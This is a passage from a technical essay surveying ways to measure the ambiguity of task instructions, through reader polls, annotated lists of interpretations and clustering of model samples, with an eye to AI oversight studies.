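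To classify an ambiguity, the researchers calculate each reading's certainty, meaning the share of judges who chose it, and set a threshold. The ambiguity is innocuous if some reading's certainty exceeds the threshold, and nocuous otherwise. People writing requirements for a safety-critical system would set the threshold high, and people drafting informal notes could set it lower.

One of the phrases was "security and privacy requirements". Twelve of the seventeen judges took it to mean requirements for security and requirements for privacy. One took "requirements" to go only with "privacy", and four called the phrase ambiguous. The leading reading has a certainty of 12/17, or 71%, so the phrase is innocuous at a threshold of 60% and nocuous at 80%. Chantree also tried leaving out the "ambiguous" answers, which raises the certainty to 12/13, or 92%, and makes the phrase innocuous at both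 thresholds.

With only seventeen judges, the sampling error is also large. The 95% Wilson interval for 12 out of 17 runs from about 47% to 87%, so a different seventeen people could have reversed the verdict at either threshold.

Even a high agreement threshold permits considerable disagreement. Suppose 80% of readers share one reading and 20% share another. Two readers picked at random then agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. An overseer and an expert would still read a task that just meets an 80% threshold differently about a third of the time.

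Yang and colleagues extended the method to pronouns. They collected 200 cases from 11 requirements documents and divided them among five online surveys, which 38 computing professionals answered. The surveys highlighted each pronoun and the nouns it might refer to, and at least 13 people judged each case. The share of cases that counted as nocuous depended heavily on the threshold.

| Threshold | Pronoun cases counted as nocuous |
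|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 60% | 21.5% |
| 70% | 33% |
| 80% | 48% |
| 90% | 62.5% |
| 100% (unanimity) | 80% |

Even the sentence that split readers seven to six counts as innocuous at the lowest threshold, because seven out of thirteen is 54%. One judge's mistake is enough to make a case count as nocuous at the highest. Yang and colleagues suggest a threshold between 70% and 90%, to allow for some mistakes. But the share of nocuous cases nearly doubles across that range, so a count of "ambiguous" tasks means little unless the threshold is reported too.

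Both projects also tried to predict the judges' verdicts from the text alone, so that a writer could get a warning without running a poll. Chantree compared his software with calling every case nocuous and with calling every case innocuous. It clearly beat both only at thresholds between 50% and 60%, where it gained up to 14 percentage points in accuracy. *A Methodology for Automatic Identification of Nocuous Ambiguity* (Yang, de Roeck and colleagues, 2010) reported a larger gain on the same phrases, about 21% at best. Pronouns were harder to judge. At a threshold of 80%, the 2011 software caught 98% of the nocuous cases, but only 56% of the cases it flagged were nocuous. Flagging every case would have given 48%. These tools are much older than today's language models, but their results suggest that disagreement is hard to predict from a sentence's surface features.

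Chantree accepts that a sentence can be nocuous under his model, because readers tend to split on it, without causing any misunderstanding. In "We are arranging a birthday party for John", either the party or the arranging could be for John, but if one is true, the other usually is too. Researchers running an oversight study would therefore have to check separately that the competing readings call for different results.

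### Designing a poll of readers

Judges in the nocuous-ambiguity studies could choose from a fixed list of answers because grammar determined the options. An open-ended task, such as the manager's request for something "better", has no such list, so readers have to produce their own interpretations, and the form in which they do so affects the result.

Restating the task is the most direct form, but people tend to copy the troublesome word. If all twenty readers write "She wants to know whether support improved", the poll records perfect agreement even if they understand "improved" differently. The instructions can forbid the original wording, or ask each reader to describe one plausible result that the requester would reject. Asking for a short plan makes readers commit to a reading more clearly, as when someone writes "compare median reply times for the two quarters". But two people may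 plan different methods for the same reading, and a careless sorter will count them as two readings. Restatements are probably the better basis for the count, with plans used to check whether people with similar restatements would do the same job.

Asking people whether a task is ambiguous works much less well. Massey and colleagues gave 17 participants from a graduate course a taxonomy of ambiguity and 50 minutes to find ambiguities in 104 lines of American health-records regulation. Each found about 33 on average, but their agreement on which paragraphs were unambiguous was only 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Participants mainly interested in technology reported 1.8 times as many cases of missing detail as those interested in policy or business, while the policy and business group reported 4.4 times as many words with several meanings. People seem to judge ambiguity very differently,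 but anyone who understands a task at all can say what they would do.

Such differences in background also matter for choosing readers. Yang and colleagues treat ambiguity as a joint property of a text and a group of readers. The same requirement may be perfectly clear to programmers who know the field and unclear to the translator of the user manual. For an oversight study, the readers should therefore resemble the people who will take part, and the researchers should poll overseers and experts separately. If $p_i$ is the share of overseers who hold reading $i$ and $q_i$ the share of experts, the chance that an overseer and an expert agree is

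$$\sum_i p_i q_i$$

Suppose eight of ten overseers think "better" means faster replies and two think it means higher satisfaction, while two of ten experts think it means faster replies and eight think it means higher satisfaction. Two random readers from the same group agree 68% of the time, but an overseer and an expert agree only 32% of the time. Polling one group would miss most of the disagreement, and pooling the two would give 50% agreement, which matches neither the rate within groups nor the rate between them.

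Readers also need the same context as the study's participants. One of the pronoun cases mentioned a 24-bit identifier and then stated that "it uniquely defines an event". Seven of 13 judges couldn't decide what "it" was. The survey had left out the paragraph's heading, which was the identifier's name and might well have told them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that missing context made some cases look more ambiguous than they would to an informed reader of the whole document. Giving readers background that the overseers won't have distorts a poll in the other direction.

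Researchers then have to merge answers that differ only in wording. In another of the pronoun cases, a subsystem checks "the CCSDS parameters" and "stores these parameters if they are valid". Seven judges said that "they" meant "the CCSDS parameters" and seven said "these parameters". Both phrases refer to the same parameters, and once the researchers merged them, agreement was 100%.

For some kinds of text, logic can make merging readings less subjective. "If the customer has paid, ship the order" might leave open what happens to unpaid orders, or might forbid shipping them, and each reading has its own logical formula. *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues, 2021) mapped practitioners' readings of conditional sentences to such formulas and found that the readings differed. Software can compare the formulas. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing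 of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a logic solver flagged 12 of 64 dialysis requirements, though the readings came from a model. Ordinary tasks such as "better customer support" are hard to write as formulas, so they still need human sorters, ideally two who work separately and report where they differ.

The researchers must also decide how many people to ask. Berry (2007), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements Documents*, quotes a test from the software engineer Alan Davis, in which a sentence is probably ambiguous if ten people give more than one interpretation of it. Berry objects that an eleventh person may always find another. If one person in ten holds a certain reading, a poll of ten will miss it 35% of the time. Polling more people reduces that risk, but eventually almost every sentence fails Davis's test because of somebody's eccentric reading. A threshold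 on the share of readers who hold a reading doesn't get stricter as the poll grows, and the coverage estimate indicates how much the poll has probably missed.

### Readers who notice only one reading

The main objection to relying on readers is that people are bad at noticing ambiguity. Berry describes subconscious disambiguation, an idea he credits to Gause, in which a reader understands an ambiguous phrase one way without being aware of any other. A client who wants shelter may picture an igloo while the analyst pictures a space station, and neither sees anything to ask about.

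Ambiguity that nobody notices can be extremely dangerous. Chantree gives the example of the 1977 Tenerife disaster, the worst in aviation history, in which a Dutch pilot told air traffic control, "We are now at takeoff". One man took this to mean that the plane was in position on the runway and the other that it was taking off, and probably neither realised that the words allowed both readings. Chantree calls this unacknowledged ambiguity and considers it worse than the kind readers notice, because nobody will rewrite the sentence.

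The objection rules out asking one careful person whether a task is clear. It is much weaker against a poll, because no reader has to notice more than one interpretation. Nine people may be sure that the manager means reply times, while five are equally sure that she means satisfaction. Comparing their answers reveals the ambiguity even though none of the fourteen noticed it.

A poll works best here if it doesn't show people the alternative readings. Chantree's questionnaire did show them, and among the judges who didn't share a phrase's leading reading, about 81% answered "ambiguous" and 19% chose the other reading. Without the options, many of those who answered "ambiguous" would probably have picked one reading and thought no more about it, as an overseer would. Asking people to restate the text in their own words reproduces that behaviour better than multiple choice does.

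But polling more people can't reveal an assumption that all of them share. Gause and Weinberg caught themselves writing about the "structure" to be built while discussing the request for protection from the environment, although the request was only for a "means". Moving south for the winter would also be a means. If a thousand designers all assume they are designing a building, their answers will vary widely without showing that the request allows anything else.

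Most shared assumptions are useful. "All the lights in any room have a single on-off switch" could mean one switch per light or one per room. Berry compares it with "All persons have a unique national insurance number", which has the same grammar, but nobody imagines that the whole population shares one number. Agreement in a poll looks the same whether it comes from knowledge like this or from a shared mistake.

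In an oversight study, an assumption does no harm as long as everyone involved shares it, including the grader. Suppose all twenty readers take "last quarter" to mean July to September, and so do the model and the overseer. If the expert grading the report uses a financial year that ends in August, a good report will get a bad mark, and the poll won't have revealed the mismatch. The grader should write down a reading of the task before seeing the poll. If none of the twenty readers gave that reading, their agreement doesn't show that the task is clear.

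## The view that annotators should list the interpretations

The main reason to have a few trained annotators write out every interpretation they think a task supports is that, by looking for other readings, they may find an assumption that all readers share, which a poll would miss. A second person can also check the list and strike out any entry that the words don't support. Each entry can have its own correct answer, which would help in an oversight study. If the answer key for the manager's request has one verdict for reply times and another for satisfaction, an expert who would have measured satisfaction can still recognise a sound analysis of reply times, and the overseer who supervised it gets credit.

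### One question, several answers

Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) set the pattern for this kind of list in *AMBIGQA*. They had crowdworkers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each of 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Workers who found more than one answer rewrote the question once for each, changing as little as possible, so that each version had a single correct answer.

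One question, "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?", looks clear but has two possible answers. According to Wikipedia, the film premiered at the Odeon Leicester Square in London on 4 November 2001 and reached British and American cinemas on 16 November. The dataset therefore has two versions of the question, one that adds "at the Odeon Leicester Square" and has the earlier date as its answer, and one that adds "in cinemas" and has the later date.

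Two workers separately wrote a list for each development and test question. Unless the two lists matched exactly, a third worker either marked each list as correct or incorrect, or combined the valid entries into a new list. One worker wrote the list for each training question, and no one checked it.

| Set | Questions | One answer | Two | Three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10,036 | 53% | 24% | 14% | 10% |
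| Development | 2,002 | 49% | 23% | 14% | 13% |
| Test | 2,004 | 44% | 24% | 16% | 16% |

More than half of the development and test questions had several answers. Min and colleagues suspect that the share is lower among the training questions because a worker alone misses some answers. If so, the measured ambiguity of a question depends partly on how many people looked for answers.

Two workers who searched separately often came back with different lists. Min and colleagues compared the lists by F1 score, which combines the share of one list that appears in the other with the share the other way round. If one worker had found both Harry Potter dates and another only the cinema date, those shares would be $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and 1, giving

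$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1}{\tfrac{1}{2} + 1} = 0.67$$

The average on the development set was 0.61. The two lists matched exactly for 37% of questions, and validators accepted both lists for another 39%. For the remaining 24%, one worker had missed an answer or included a wrong one. Agreement on the validations was much higher. When two of the researchers redid 50 validations, their average F1 score against the workers was 0.89.

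The finished lists also seem fairly complete, at least for factual questions. About 29% of the development lists lacked the original dataset's answer, but when Min and colleagues examined 50 of these cases, they judged their own lists correct in 46. Most of the mismatches came from differences in wording, mistakes in the original answer, or answers that had changed over time.

But a list doesn't show how common each reading is. Few people who ask when a film came out want the date of its premiere, and all twenty readers in a poll would probably choose the cinema release, but a list gives both dates equal weight. For an oversight study, the poll is a better guide to whether an overseer and an expert would agree, while the list is more useful for identifying possible causes when they disagree.

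### Other tests for telling readings apart

A statement has no answer to look up, so *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes readings by what follows from them. Each of the 1,645 examples in its dataset, AmbiEnt, pairs two sentences, and annotators label whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. If different readings lead to different labels, the annotators give every label and rewrite the ambiguous sentence to fit each one. Linguistics students annotated most of the examples, with two students per example. One of the researchers then merged their annotations and could add readings that both students had missed. About 35% of the examples were ambiguous.

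In one example, the first sentence is "John and Anna are married" and the second is "John and Anna are not a couple". Four of nine crowdworkers saw a contradiction. All nine saw one when the first sentence was changed to "John and Anna are married to each other", and none did when it was changed to "John and Anna are both married".

The same thing happened across the ambiguous examples, where chance-corrected agreement on the labels rose from 0.12 for the original sentences to 0.67 for the rewritten ones. This is the best evidence in favour of lists, because it shows that much of the disagreement came from specific readings that somebody could write down. The crowdworkers also accepted 96.7% of the listed readings as possible, so people can recognise readings they might never have thought of. They were rather generous, though, and accepted 46.7% of the decoys, which were the original sentences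 machine-translated into Yoruba and back. Some decoys were faithful paraphrases, so not all of those acceptances were mistakes.

The number of readings in AmbiEnt depends on the second sentence. If that sentence were "John is a bachelor", both readings of "John and Anna are married" would contradict it and the example would count as unambiguous. Liu and colleagues chose this test partly because they consider listing every interpretation impractical. They cite a count in which 5% of the sentences in one collection had at least 650,000 possible analyses, mostly differing in the scope of words like "every" and "some" in ways no ordinary reader would notice.

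Database questions allow a stricter test. In *AMBROSIA*, Saparina and Lapata (2024) count a question as ambiguous if it fits at least two database queries that return different results. For example, "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" could apply the budget to both genres or only to thrillers. Annotators wrote the questions and put each interpretation into plain words, and the researchers ran the queries to confirm that the results differed. The dataset has 1,277 ambiguous questions. In 863 of them, the ambiguity comes from sentence structure, as in the film example. These have exactly two interpretations each because their templates allow only two. The other 414 use a general term such as "banking institution", which could mean a bank, a branch or both. These have two or three interpretations each, and the published totals imply that 411 have three.

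A later paper by the same researchers, *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), trains a model to respond to an ambiguous request with a set of interpretations, each paired with its own answer. Training requires human annotations only for the answers, since written interpretations are expensive to collect. The model can give at most five pairs. Saparina and Lapata explain that five covers most of the ambiguous cases in existing datasets and that a clarifying question may work better when there are more. In the two datasets they trained on, ambiguous questions have 2.2 to 2.3 answers on average and never more than four. But one of those datasets, AMBROSIA, used templates that allowed at most three readings, so the limit of five is based partly on data in which the number of interpretations was already restricted.

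Written interpretations aren't always informative either. When people checked 172 pairs of interpretations and answers from this model, they judged that the interpretation fitted its answer in about 90% of them. The failures included interpretations that merely paraphrased the request and a few that were little more than "The question is ambiguous".

Annotators can save work by grading the request instead of listing its interpretations. *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) describes the ClariQ challenge, for which annotators scored how much each request to a search assistant needed clarification, from 1 to 4. According to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a 4 means that a search engine couldn't possibly guess what the user wants. "What is average charitable donation?" scored 1 and "I'm looking for information on worm" scored 4. Two annotators graded each request, and a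 third settled disagreements. *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2021) reports agreement of 0.78.

That is good agreement, but it's less clear what the annotators agreed about. "What is von Willebrand Disease?" scored 3, although it has essentially one reading. The question is broad, and a paragraph or a textbook could answer it. *ConvAI3* calls a question ambiguous if it has more than one possible answer, which mixes ambiguity with open-endedness. The grades may also miss readings that a list would record. *Unsupervised Question Clarity Prediction Through Retrieved Item Coherency* (2022) points out that ClariQ might not treat a question as ambiguous if one reply could include both answers. Nobody can check from a grade alone which readings the annotator had in mind.

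| Scheme | What annotators supply | When two readings count as different | Limit on readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | An answer and a rewritten question for each reading | The answers differ | Three if the answer changes over time, otherwise none |
| Liu and colleagues | A label and a rewritten sentence for each reading | The relation to a second sentence differs | Three |
| Saparina and Lapata, 2024 | A plain-language version of each reading | The database results differ | Two or three, depending on the type |
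| Saparina and Lapata, 2025 | Answers only, with a model writing the readings | The answers differ | Five |
| Aliannejadi and colleagues | A grade from 1 to 4 | No test | No list |

### What breaks in open-ended work

Annotators can list readings of real requests. In *Towards Better Requirements from the Crowd* (K C, Ghandiparsi and colleagues, 2025), two annotators studied 50 feature requests that users had posted for the messaging app Signal and the social network Mastodon. They marked ambiguous words, wrote out the possible meanings, noted missing information, and explained whether each problem could affect later development work. They found ambiguity in 22 requests and missing information in 22; 10 had both. Each request took 15 to 20 minutes.

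Agreement was 0.61 on ambiguity and 0.64 on missing information, far above the 0.04 that Massey and colleagues found among graduate students reading health regulations. The tasks differed, but shared written guidelines and weekly meetings probably helped.

One of their examples shows how such lists can grow too long. A user asked for a way to delete old contact keys because several friends had changed their numbers, and added, "Let us long press them for deleting". The annotators recorded "friends" and "contact keys" as possible meanings of "them". The request's title was "Deletion of contact keys", so a developer would be unlikely to choose "friends". Developers asked for no clarification on 39 of the 50 requests. They may have overlooked real problems, but may also have found some of the listed ones easy to resolve.

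Open-ended tasks also lack a short answer that would show whether two readings differ. Tang and colleagues require each clarification to have exactly one answer and to keep the original question's meaning. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" has one answer, but it can't clarify a question about who voiced the snake because it changes the meaning. "Did the median time to first reply fall last quarter?" just about meets their standard as a clarification of the manager's message. If she had asked for a plan to improve customer support, no clarification could meet that standard. A plan for faster replies might involve hiring people or changing the software, and each of those leaves further choices, so an annotator who kept clarifying until only one plan was acceptable would end up writing the plan.

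So the annotator has to stop somewhere, and nothing in the task shows where. In *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured*, Liu, Althoff and Heer (2019) asked nine researchers what they could have done differently in their own published analyses. The researchers first recalled alternatives freely, then worked through a checklist, and finally the interviewers raised options they had prepared in case the researchers overlooked them. If people need this much prompting about their own work, an annotator who sees a task for the first time will surely miss some interpretations.

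A fixed checklist at least gives every annotator the same stopping point. *AmbigNLG* (2024) sorts the ambiguities in writing instructions into six types (context, keywords, length, planning, style and theme), based on 100 examples. But ambiguity between faster replies and happier customers doesn't fit neatly into any of these types, and it matters far more than ambiguity about the report's length.

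Limiting the number of readings makes annotation manageable but removes differences among the most ambiguous tasks. Min and colleagues told workers to list no more than the three most recent events when an answer depended on the date, as with the release of "the new family guy season". Workers could also skip a question if it was too ambiguous, such as "When did the new tax cuts go into effect?" Both rules are reasonable for a question-answering dataset, but in a measure of ambiguity they would give a task with thirty readings the same score as a task with three, or no score at all. The coverage estimate can't recover the missing readings from a merged list, because it requires the number of people who came up with each reading.

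### Listing decisions instead of readings

Defenders of lists reasonably reply that annotators don't have to write out complete readings. They can instead list the decisions that someone doing the task would face and that would change the result, like the choices in the returns-policy example. Each decision is small enough to discuss and check.

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) tried something similar with data analysis in *BLADE*. They gave 11 experts research questions and datasets, with 12 questions in all, including whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The experts analysed the data independently and recorded every decision, such as whether to account for a player's physique and whether body mass index was a fair measure of it. They then judged whether one another's decisions were justifiable and discussed the unclear cases. The benchmark accepts the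 resulting 536 decisions. Two pieces of code count as the same decision if they produce the same column of data, so the equivalence rule is partly mechanical even though the task is open-ended.

The experts agreed with 80% of their colleagues' choices about what to include and 75% of their choices about how to process the data. For the decisions GPT-4 added, agreement fell to 13% and 27%. Today's models would probably do better, but the result is still a reason to check any additions to a list.

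However, most of these decisions aren't interpretations of the question. Two analysts may understand the question about red cards identically and still disagree about how to handle body mass index. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) warns that a benchmark for open-ended analysis can mark a defensible choice of method as wrong if the instructions don't specify the method. A list of decisions would reveal that risk, but somebody would still have to separate the requester's decisions from the ones she would leave to the analyst.

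*Tell Me More!*, by Qian, He and colleagues (2024), comes closer to the requester's point of view. For more than 1,300 tasks that people might give an AI agent, annotators listed missing details, with possible options and an importance rating from 1 to 3 for each. GPT-4 wrote the first drafts, so the lists may partly reflect the kinds of details GPT-4 tends to generate. The vague tasks averaged about 3.6 missing details and 11 options. Only about a sixth of the details had the highest importance rating, so a simple count would include mostly less important ones.

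The importance levels can also mislead. For "Locate the best yoga class in my city", the city is at level 3 because nobody can search without it, while the criteria for "best" are at level 2 because they only improve the match with the user's preferences. By the same logic, what the manager means by "better" would be at level 2, even though it can change the answer from yes to no. For measuring ambiguity, how a missing detail affects the result matters more than whether the work can start without it.

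Here is what an annotator might list for the manager's request to know whether customer support got better last quarter.

| Decision | Options | Could it change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| What "better" means | The six readings from the poll | Yes |
| What to compare last quarter with | The previous quarter, or the same quarter last year | Yes |
| Whose contacts count | All customers, or business customers only | Yes, if the two groups had different experiences |
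| How to average reply times | Mean or median | Yes, if a few replies were extremely slow |
| How to present the answer | A short message or slides | No |

The choice of presentation doesn't count unless the manager cares about it for another reason. The choice of average can change the verdict, but most managers would leave it to the analyst. The other three decisions alone give more than twenty combinations, although the twenty readers in the poll produced only six groups. None of the six groups specified a comparison period, probably because each reader assumed one without thinking about it.

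Suppose the median time to first reply was five hours, down from six in the previous quarter but up from four a year earlier. Satisfaction was 4.1 out of 5, down from 4.3 in the previous quarter but up from 3.9 a year earlier. Support got better if the manager means reply times compared with the previous quarter, or satisfaction compared with a year earlier, and it got worse under the other two readings. An annotator who sorted the four readings by their answers would find only two groups, each made up of two readings that differ in both measure and comparison period, while the list of decisions distinguishes all four.

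Annotators usually won't have the company's figures, so they have to ask whether a decision could change the verdict under plausible figures. They also need a rule for what counts as one decision. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives sensible rules in its instructions to a model that merges lists of analytical choices. Different values of the same choice belong together, so "previous quarter" and "last year" are two options for one decision. Choices that only tend to go together stay separate. An implementation detail gets its own entry only if changing it alone would raise a different and meaningful question about the result. The model must also rank the decisions without seeing any results, which suits a measure taken before anyone judges an output.

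Researchers can use such a list to clarify a task as well as to score it. For example, they could tell every participant that the manager means satisfaction and wants a comparison with last year. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) similarly added follow-up questions and answers to underspecified queries, which sometimes changed the conclusions of an evaluation.

Researchers who want to keep the task as people would phrase it can poll readers on each decision to get the weights that a list of interpretations lacks. They should ask readers to restate the task in their own words before showing anyone the options.

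## The view that model samples can stand in for readers

Having twenty people read each task takes a long time when a study has hundreds of tasks, and trained annotators take even longer. A language model can attempt or restate the same task hundreds of times in an afternoon. At the prices Richter and Papadakis paid, ten programs for a short coding task cost about three cents.

Each sample is also independent, like a response in a well-run poll, because the model is given only the task, without a list of alternatives or any other samples. Models learned from a great deal of human writing, so common human readings should often appear among the samples. In an oversight study, a model does the work, so its samples show directly how that participant reads the task rather than standing in for another reader.

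Researchers have sampled different things, though. Some sample finished programs or answers, which vary for many reasons, including mistakes. Others sample written-out interpretations, which come closer to what a model takes the request to mean. Others sample paraphrases of the request, which show how much a model's rewordings differ, but those differences may or may not have much to do with the request's meaning.

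### Grouping programs by what they do

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses semantic clustering in a four-step procedure to decide when a coding assistant should ask its user a question.

1. A model writes some test inputs for the task, including awkward ones. Software makes many more through small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
2. The model writes several programs from the same description, with enough randomness for them to differ.
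3. Software runs every program on every input and groups the programs whose outputs all match.
4. If there is only one group, the description counts as clear and the user gets one of the programs. If there are more, it counts as ambiguous, and the model compares a program from each group to work out what to ask.

One of their examples is the description "Write a function to sort a list of elements", which doesn't specify ascending or descending order. Suppose a model writes three programs and the software runs each one on two inputs.

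| Program | Output for [2, 2] | Output for [3, 1, 2] | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: built-in sort, ascending | [2, 2] | [1, 2, 3] | 1 |
| B: hand-written sort, ascending | [2, 2] | [1, 2, 3] | 1 |
| C: built-in sort, descending | [2, 2] | [3, 2, 1] | 2 |

A and B share no code but behave alike, so they count as one reading. The first input alone would have put all three programs in one group. Both inputs together split them into two groups, with shares of two thirds and one third, for an entropy of 0.64 nats and an effective number of 1.9. Mu and colleagues' rule does not use the shares and flags the task even if only one program behaves differently.

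The rule flagged 140 of 427 short Python tasks. Ten people then answered the model's questions about those tasks, an average of 2.85 per task. With their answers, GPT-4's first attempt passed the tests on 80.8% of all 427 tasks, up from 71.0%. A rival tool that asked questions about every task, clear or not, reached 73.8%.

The questions were evidently useful, but the gain is weak evidence that the 140 tasks were ambiguous. The people answering had seen unit tests with the expected outputs, so they could describe the correct behaviour whether or not the task description had specified it. Mu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method doesn't suit programs that take images or files as input, and that it works poorly for programs that return no value to compare.

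In *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (2025), Jia, Morris and colleagues built on this work with SpecFix, a tool that rewrites the description instead of asking the user. It samples 20 programs per task and computes the entropy of the groups. For a task that began "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels", 90% of the programs from the model DeepSeek-V3 changed the case of consonants only. The other 10% correctly changed the case of every letter and then replaced the vowels, a reading that a much smaller sample could easily have missed. The entropy for this task is 0.33 nats.

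SpecFix also checks the programs against any worked examples in the description. If at least one group satisfies all of them, it picks the largest such group. Otherwise it repairs a program from the largest group until the program fits the examples. The model then makes a small change to the description that favours the chosen behaviour over the rejected one. In the vowel task, adding the word "Additionally" made every program correct.

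The examples matter more than the entropy. In a test with GPT-4o, rewriting to lower entropy alone raised the pass rate by 0.9%, rewriting to fit the examples raised it by 4.2%, and doing both raised it by 6.8%. Entropy can fall to zero because the model has settled on the wrong reading, or it can be zero from the start because of semantic collapse. One task was to remove "repeating" connections from a graph, which could mean removing every copy or every copy after the first. All 20 programs kept the first copy, although the example in the task description showed that none should remain. The error could be detected only by checking the outputs against the example, which is already a form of judging them.

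Across three models and two benchmarks, SpecFix changed about 24% of the descriptions. The average pass rate for those descriptions rose from 46% to 61%, and the rate for all tasks rose by 4.3 points. Jia and colleagues also ran two simpler methods on the same descriptions. One applied Mu and colleagues' rule to 20 programs, and the other asked the model directly whether the description was ambiguous. The table shows the share of descriptions each method changed.

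| Method and benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-Coder | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more groups, HumanEval+ (164 tasks) | 18% | 16% | 36% |
| Two or more groups, MBPP+ (378 tasks) | 13% | 13% | 30% |
| Asking the model, HumanEval+ | 34% | 15% | 63% |
| Asking the model, MBPP+ | 44% | 37% | 83% |

An ambiguity score from one model depends on both the model and the task, since the text doesn't become twice as ambiguous when GPT-4o reads it instead of DeepSeek-V3. A study that uses several models as readers should therefore report each model's score separately. Asking models directly about ambiguity gives even less consistent results, much as it did with the graduate students who read health regulations.

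Some of the ambiguity is in the text itself. When a model received descriptions rewritten by another model, its pass rate rose by 9.6% on average, though it fell in three of the twelve pairings. The corresponding gain from a model's own rewrites was 34%. Part of this gap is expected, because each model picked tasks it had done badly on, but the rest suggests that many rewrites addressed a misunderstanding peculiar to one model.

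### Grouping answers in prose

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to written answers. It groups them by meaning and takes the entropy of the groups. They designed it to catch wrong answers, so it does not separate errors from ambiguity.

Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, tried to filter out errors in the model's answers. Asked for the original artist of "Sound of Silence", a model with suitable background documents might name Dami Im, who performed a song of that name in 2016, and Simon and Garfunkel, whose album *Sounds of Silence* came out in 1966. It might also name the wrong artist. Shi and colleagues had a model list every plausible answer, repeated this several times, and counted how often each answer appeared. They reasoned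 that rare answers are more often mistakes, so they computed entropy several times with different cut-offs for rarity. A small classifier, trained on variations of six labelled examples, then used these entropy values to judge whether the question was ambiguous.

With Llama 2 70B, the method was right on 65% of encyclopedia questions, 62% of questions about financial reports and 71% of questions about stories. Asking the same model whether a question was ambiguous gave 49%, 54% and 47%, about the same as guessing. A much smaller model trained on the full datasets did better than either, at 73% to 75%, so the main advantage of using samples is that they need hardly any labelled data. The cut-offs also have a drawback, because the classifier uses only frequencies and so can't distinguish an uncommon but legitimate reading from a rare mistake.

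### Separating the request from the model

A more principled way to deal with errors is to settle what the request means before sampling any answers. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, have one model write several clarifications of a request. For "Who is the president of this country?", a clarification might specify that the country is the United States. A model then answers the request several times with each clarification attached. If $X$ is the request, $C$ the clarification and $Y$ the answer, the entropy of the pooled answers splits into two parts:

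$$H(Y \mid X) = I(Y; C \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_{C}\big[H(Y \mid X, C)\big]$$

The last term is the average entropy that remains after clarification, which Hou and colleagues attribute mainly to the model's lack of knowledge. The mutual information $I(Y; C \mid X)$ is the entropy that clarification removes, and they use it as the measure of ambiguity.

Suppose a model with access to the company's figures answers the manager's question about customer support under two equally likely clarifications. The model answers yes in 90% of samples when "better" means faster replies and in 20% when it means higher satisfaction. The pooled answers are 55% yes, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. The entropies within the two sets are 0.33 and 0.50 nats, which average 0.41. That average comes from variation in the model's answers under each clarification, and the remaining 0.28 nats come from the ambiguity of the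 request. Semantic entropy would give only the total of 0.69 nats.

If the model had answered yes every time under both clarifications, the ambiguity score would be zero, even though the two readings would remain. The method counts readings only when they lead to different answers, so it misses the latent ambiguity that Nahum and colleagues describe.

Hou and colleagues tested the method on 200 of the Google questions that Min and colleagues annotated. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gives 50%. With GPT-3.5 answering and GPT-4 writing the clarifications, the method reached 71.7%, compared with 54.9% for semantic entropy and 55.0% for asking the model how ambiguous the question was. On deliberately ambiguous instructions that ChatGPT wrote, the method reached 81.3% and semantic entropy 66.0%.

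Replacing the model's clarifications with the annotators' own raised the figure for the Google questions to 89.8%. Poor clarifications are clearly a bottleneck, but this result probably overstates how much a better model could gain. A question counts as ambiguous in that dataset if it has more than one annotated version, so the annotators' versions reveal much of the answer.

Later tests were less favourable. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) reports that the method scored 60.7% with GPT-4 on questions from the same dataset, compared with 57.2% for semantic entropy. On Liu and colleagues' sentence pairs, with the newer GPT-5.4-mini, it scored 55.4%, slightly below semantic entropy's 57.6%. The formula is sound, but the result depends heavily on which clarifications the model writes.

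### Sampling what the user might have meant

Hou and colleagues' method still needs answers to the request. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025; preprint 2023) introduces INTENT-SIM, a method that doesn't need them. A model reads the request and writes one clarifying question, then plays the user and answers that question ten times. Another model groups the replies by meaning, and the score is the entropy of the groups.

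For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model asked whether the user meant awards won or nominations. The simulated replies chose awards won 80% of the time and nominations 20%, for an entropy of 0.50 nats. These percentages give each reading a weight, which an annotator's list does not. Zhang and Choi consider the weights essential because an assistant shouldn't interrupt when one meaning is much more likely than the others, for example to ask whether "She's from Boston" refers to Boston, Georgia.

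INTENT-SIM was tested on question answering, translation and Liu and colleagues' sentence pairs, using GPT-3 and two sizes of Llama 2. The aim was to find cases where clarification would improve the model's output. Whether it does depends on the model's knowledge as well as on the ambiguity. INTENT-SIM had the highest AUROC in four of six combinations of task and model, but its scores ranged only from 50% to 63%. For GPT-3 on question answering, it scored 62.8%, compared with 62.5% for the entropy of ordinary answers. It did best on the sentence pairs with the smaller Llama 2, where clarifying the top-scoring tenth of the examples brought 24% of the gain from clarifying all of them, while a random tenth would bring 10%.

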